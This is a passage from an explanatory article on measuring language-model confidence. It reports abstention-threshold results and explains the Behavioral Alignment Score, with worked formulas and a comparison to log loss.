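| DeepSeek V3.2, reasoning | 76.1% | 0.474 | −0.610 | −0.033 |
| Qwen3-Next, reasoning | 93.5% | 0.816 | −0.790 | −0.369 |

Applying the rule improved every model's score, so the models' stated confidence contained information that they had not used in their decisions. Wang and colleagues conclude that the models often have information about how uncertain they are but fail to act on it. Even with the rule, however, all ten models would have scored below zero, the score of a program that always abstains. With calibrated confidence, the rule would not lose points on average, but the models' stated confidence on these questions was far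 too high.

Their conclusion fits the results better on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Gemini 3 Flash had a calibration error of only 0.058 there, and applying the rule raised its average score across all penalties from 0.366 to 0.386.

The prompt may partly explain why the models tended not to abstain, because it told them to provide their "best answer" in the same sentence that asked for their confidence. The models were also mostly small or fast versions released in 2025. Even so, the contrast with GPT-4o's response to explicit thresholds suggests that a practical solution is to calculate the threshold outside the model and apply it to a confidence score that has been checked against known answers.

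### Scoring confidence by the decisions it supports

A single penalty tests confidence at only one threshold. Wu, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026), in *BAS*, propose the Behavioral Alignment Score, which averages the points a user would earn over all values of t from 0 to 1. For each t, the user accepts the answer if its confidence s is at least t. A right answer earns 1 point at every threshold up to s, so it contributes s in total. A wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) at each of those thresholds, and adding up the losses gives

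contribution of a wrong answer = s + ln(1 − s)

If the answer has probability p of being right and the model states confidence s, the average contribution to the score is s + (1 − p) × ln(1 − s). This is highest at s = p, when the stated confidence matches the probability of being right.

Log loss, another common score, also rewards honesty. It is −ln(s) for a right answer and −ln(1 − s) for a wrong one, with lower values being better. The two scores differ in how they treat a model that is too cautious:

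| Confidence and outcome | Log loss | Behavioral Alignment Score |
|---|---|---|
| 99%, wrong | 4.61 | −3.62 |
| 1%, right | 4.61 | 0.01 |
| 80%, wrong | 1.61 | −0.81 |
| 20%, right | 1.61 | 0.20 |

Log loss penalizes 99% confidence in a wrong answer and 1% confidence in a right one equally. Under the Behavioral Alignment Score, a model loses 3.62 points for the confident error but misses out on almost 1 point for the underconfident right answer. This reflects the user's situation, since a user who rejects a good answer loses at most its value, but can lose far more by accepting a bad one.

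Wu and colleagues tested the stated confidence of twelve models. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, every model scored below zero. Most of the larger models scored above zero on multiple-choice medical questions. On competition maths, GPT-4o was 11.7% accurate and scored −5.06, while GPT-oss, an open model from OpenAI, was 75.0% accurate and scored 0.57.

The score depends on accuracy as well as honesty, but GPT-4o's low accuracy does not explain its score of −5.06. If it had stated 11.7% confidence in every answer, it would have scored about 0.01. It would score roughly −5.06 by stating 99.9% confidence in every wrong answer. Wu and colleagues found that asking for several candidate answers with probabilities, or recalibrating the confidence afterwards, could improve the score.

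The heavy penalty makes the score sensitive to a few extreme values. *Confidence Reasoning Graphs* (2026), which applies the score to AI agents, points out that one near-certain error can dominate the result. A wrong answer at 100% confidence scores minus infinity, so anyone using the score has to cap confidence below 100%. Raising the cap from 99% to 99.9% changes the contribution of such an error from −3.62 to −5.91.

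An even average over all thresholds also may not suit a particular use. If the penalty for a mistake is always 3 points, the decision depends only on whether confidence is above or below 75%, so the difference between 99% and 99.9% doesn't affect it. Wu and colleagues therefore let users give more weight to the thresholds that matter to them.
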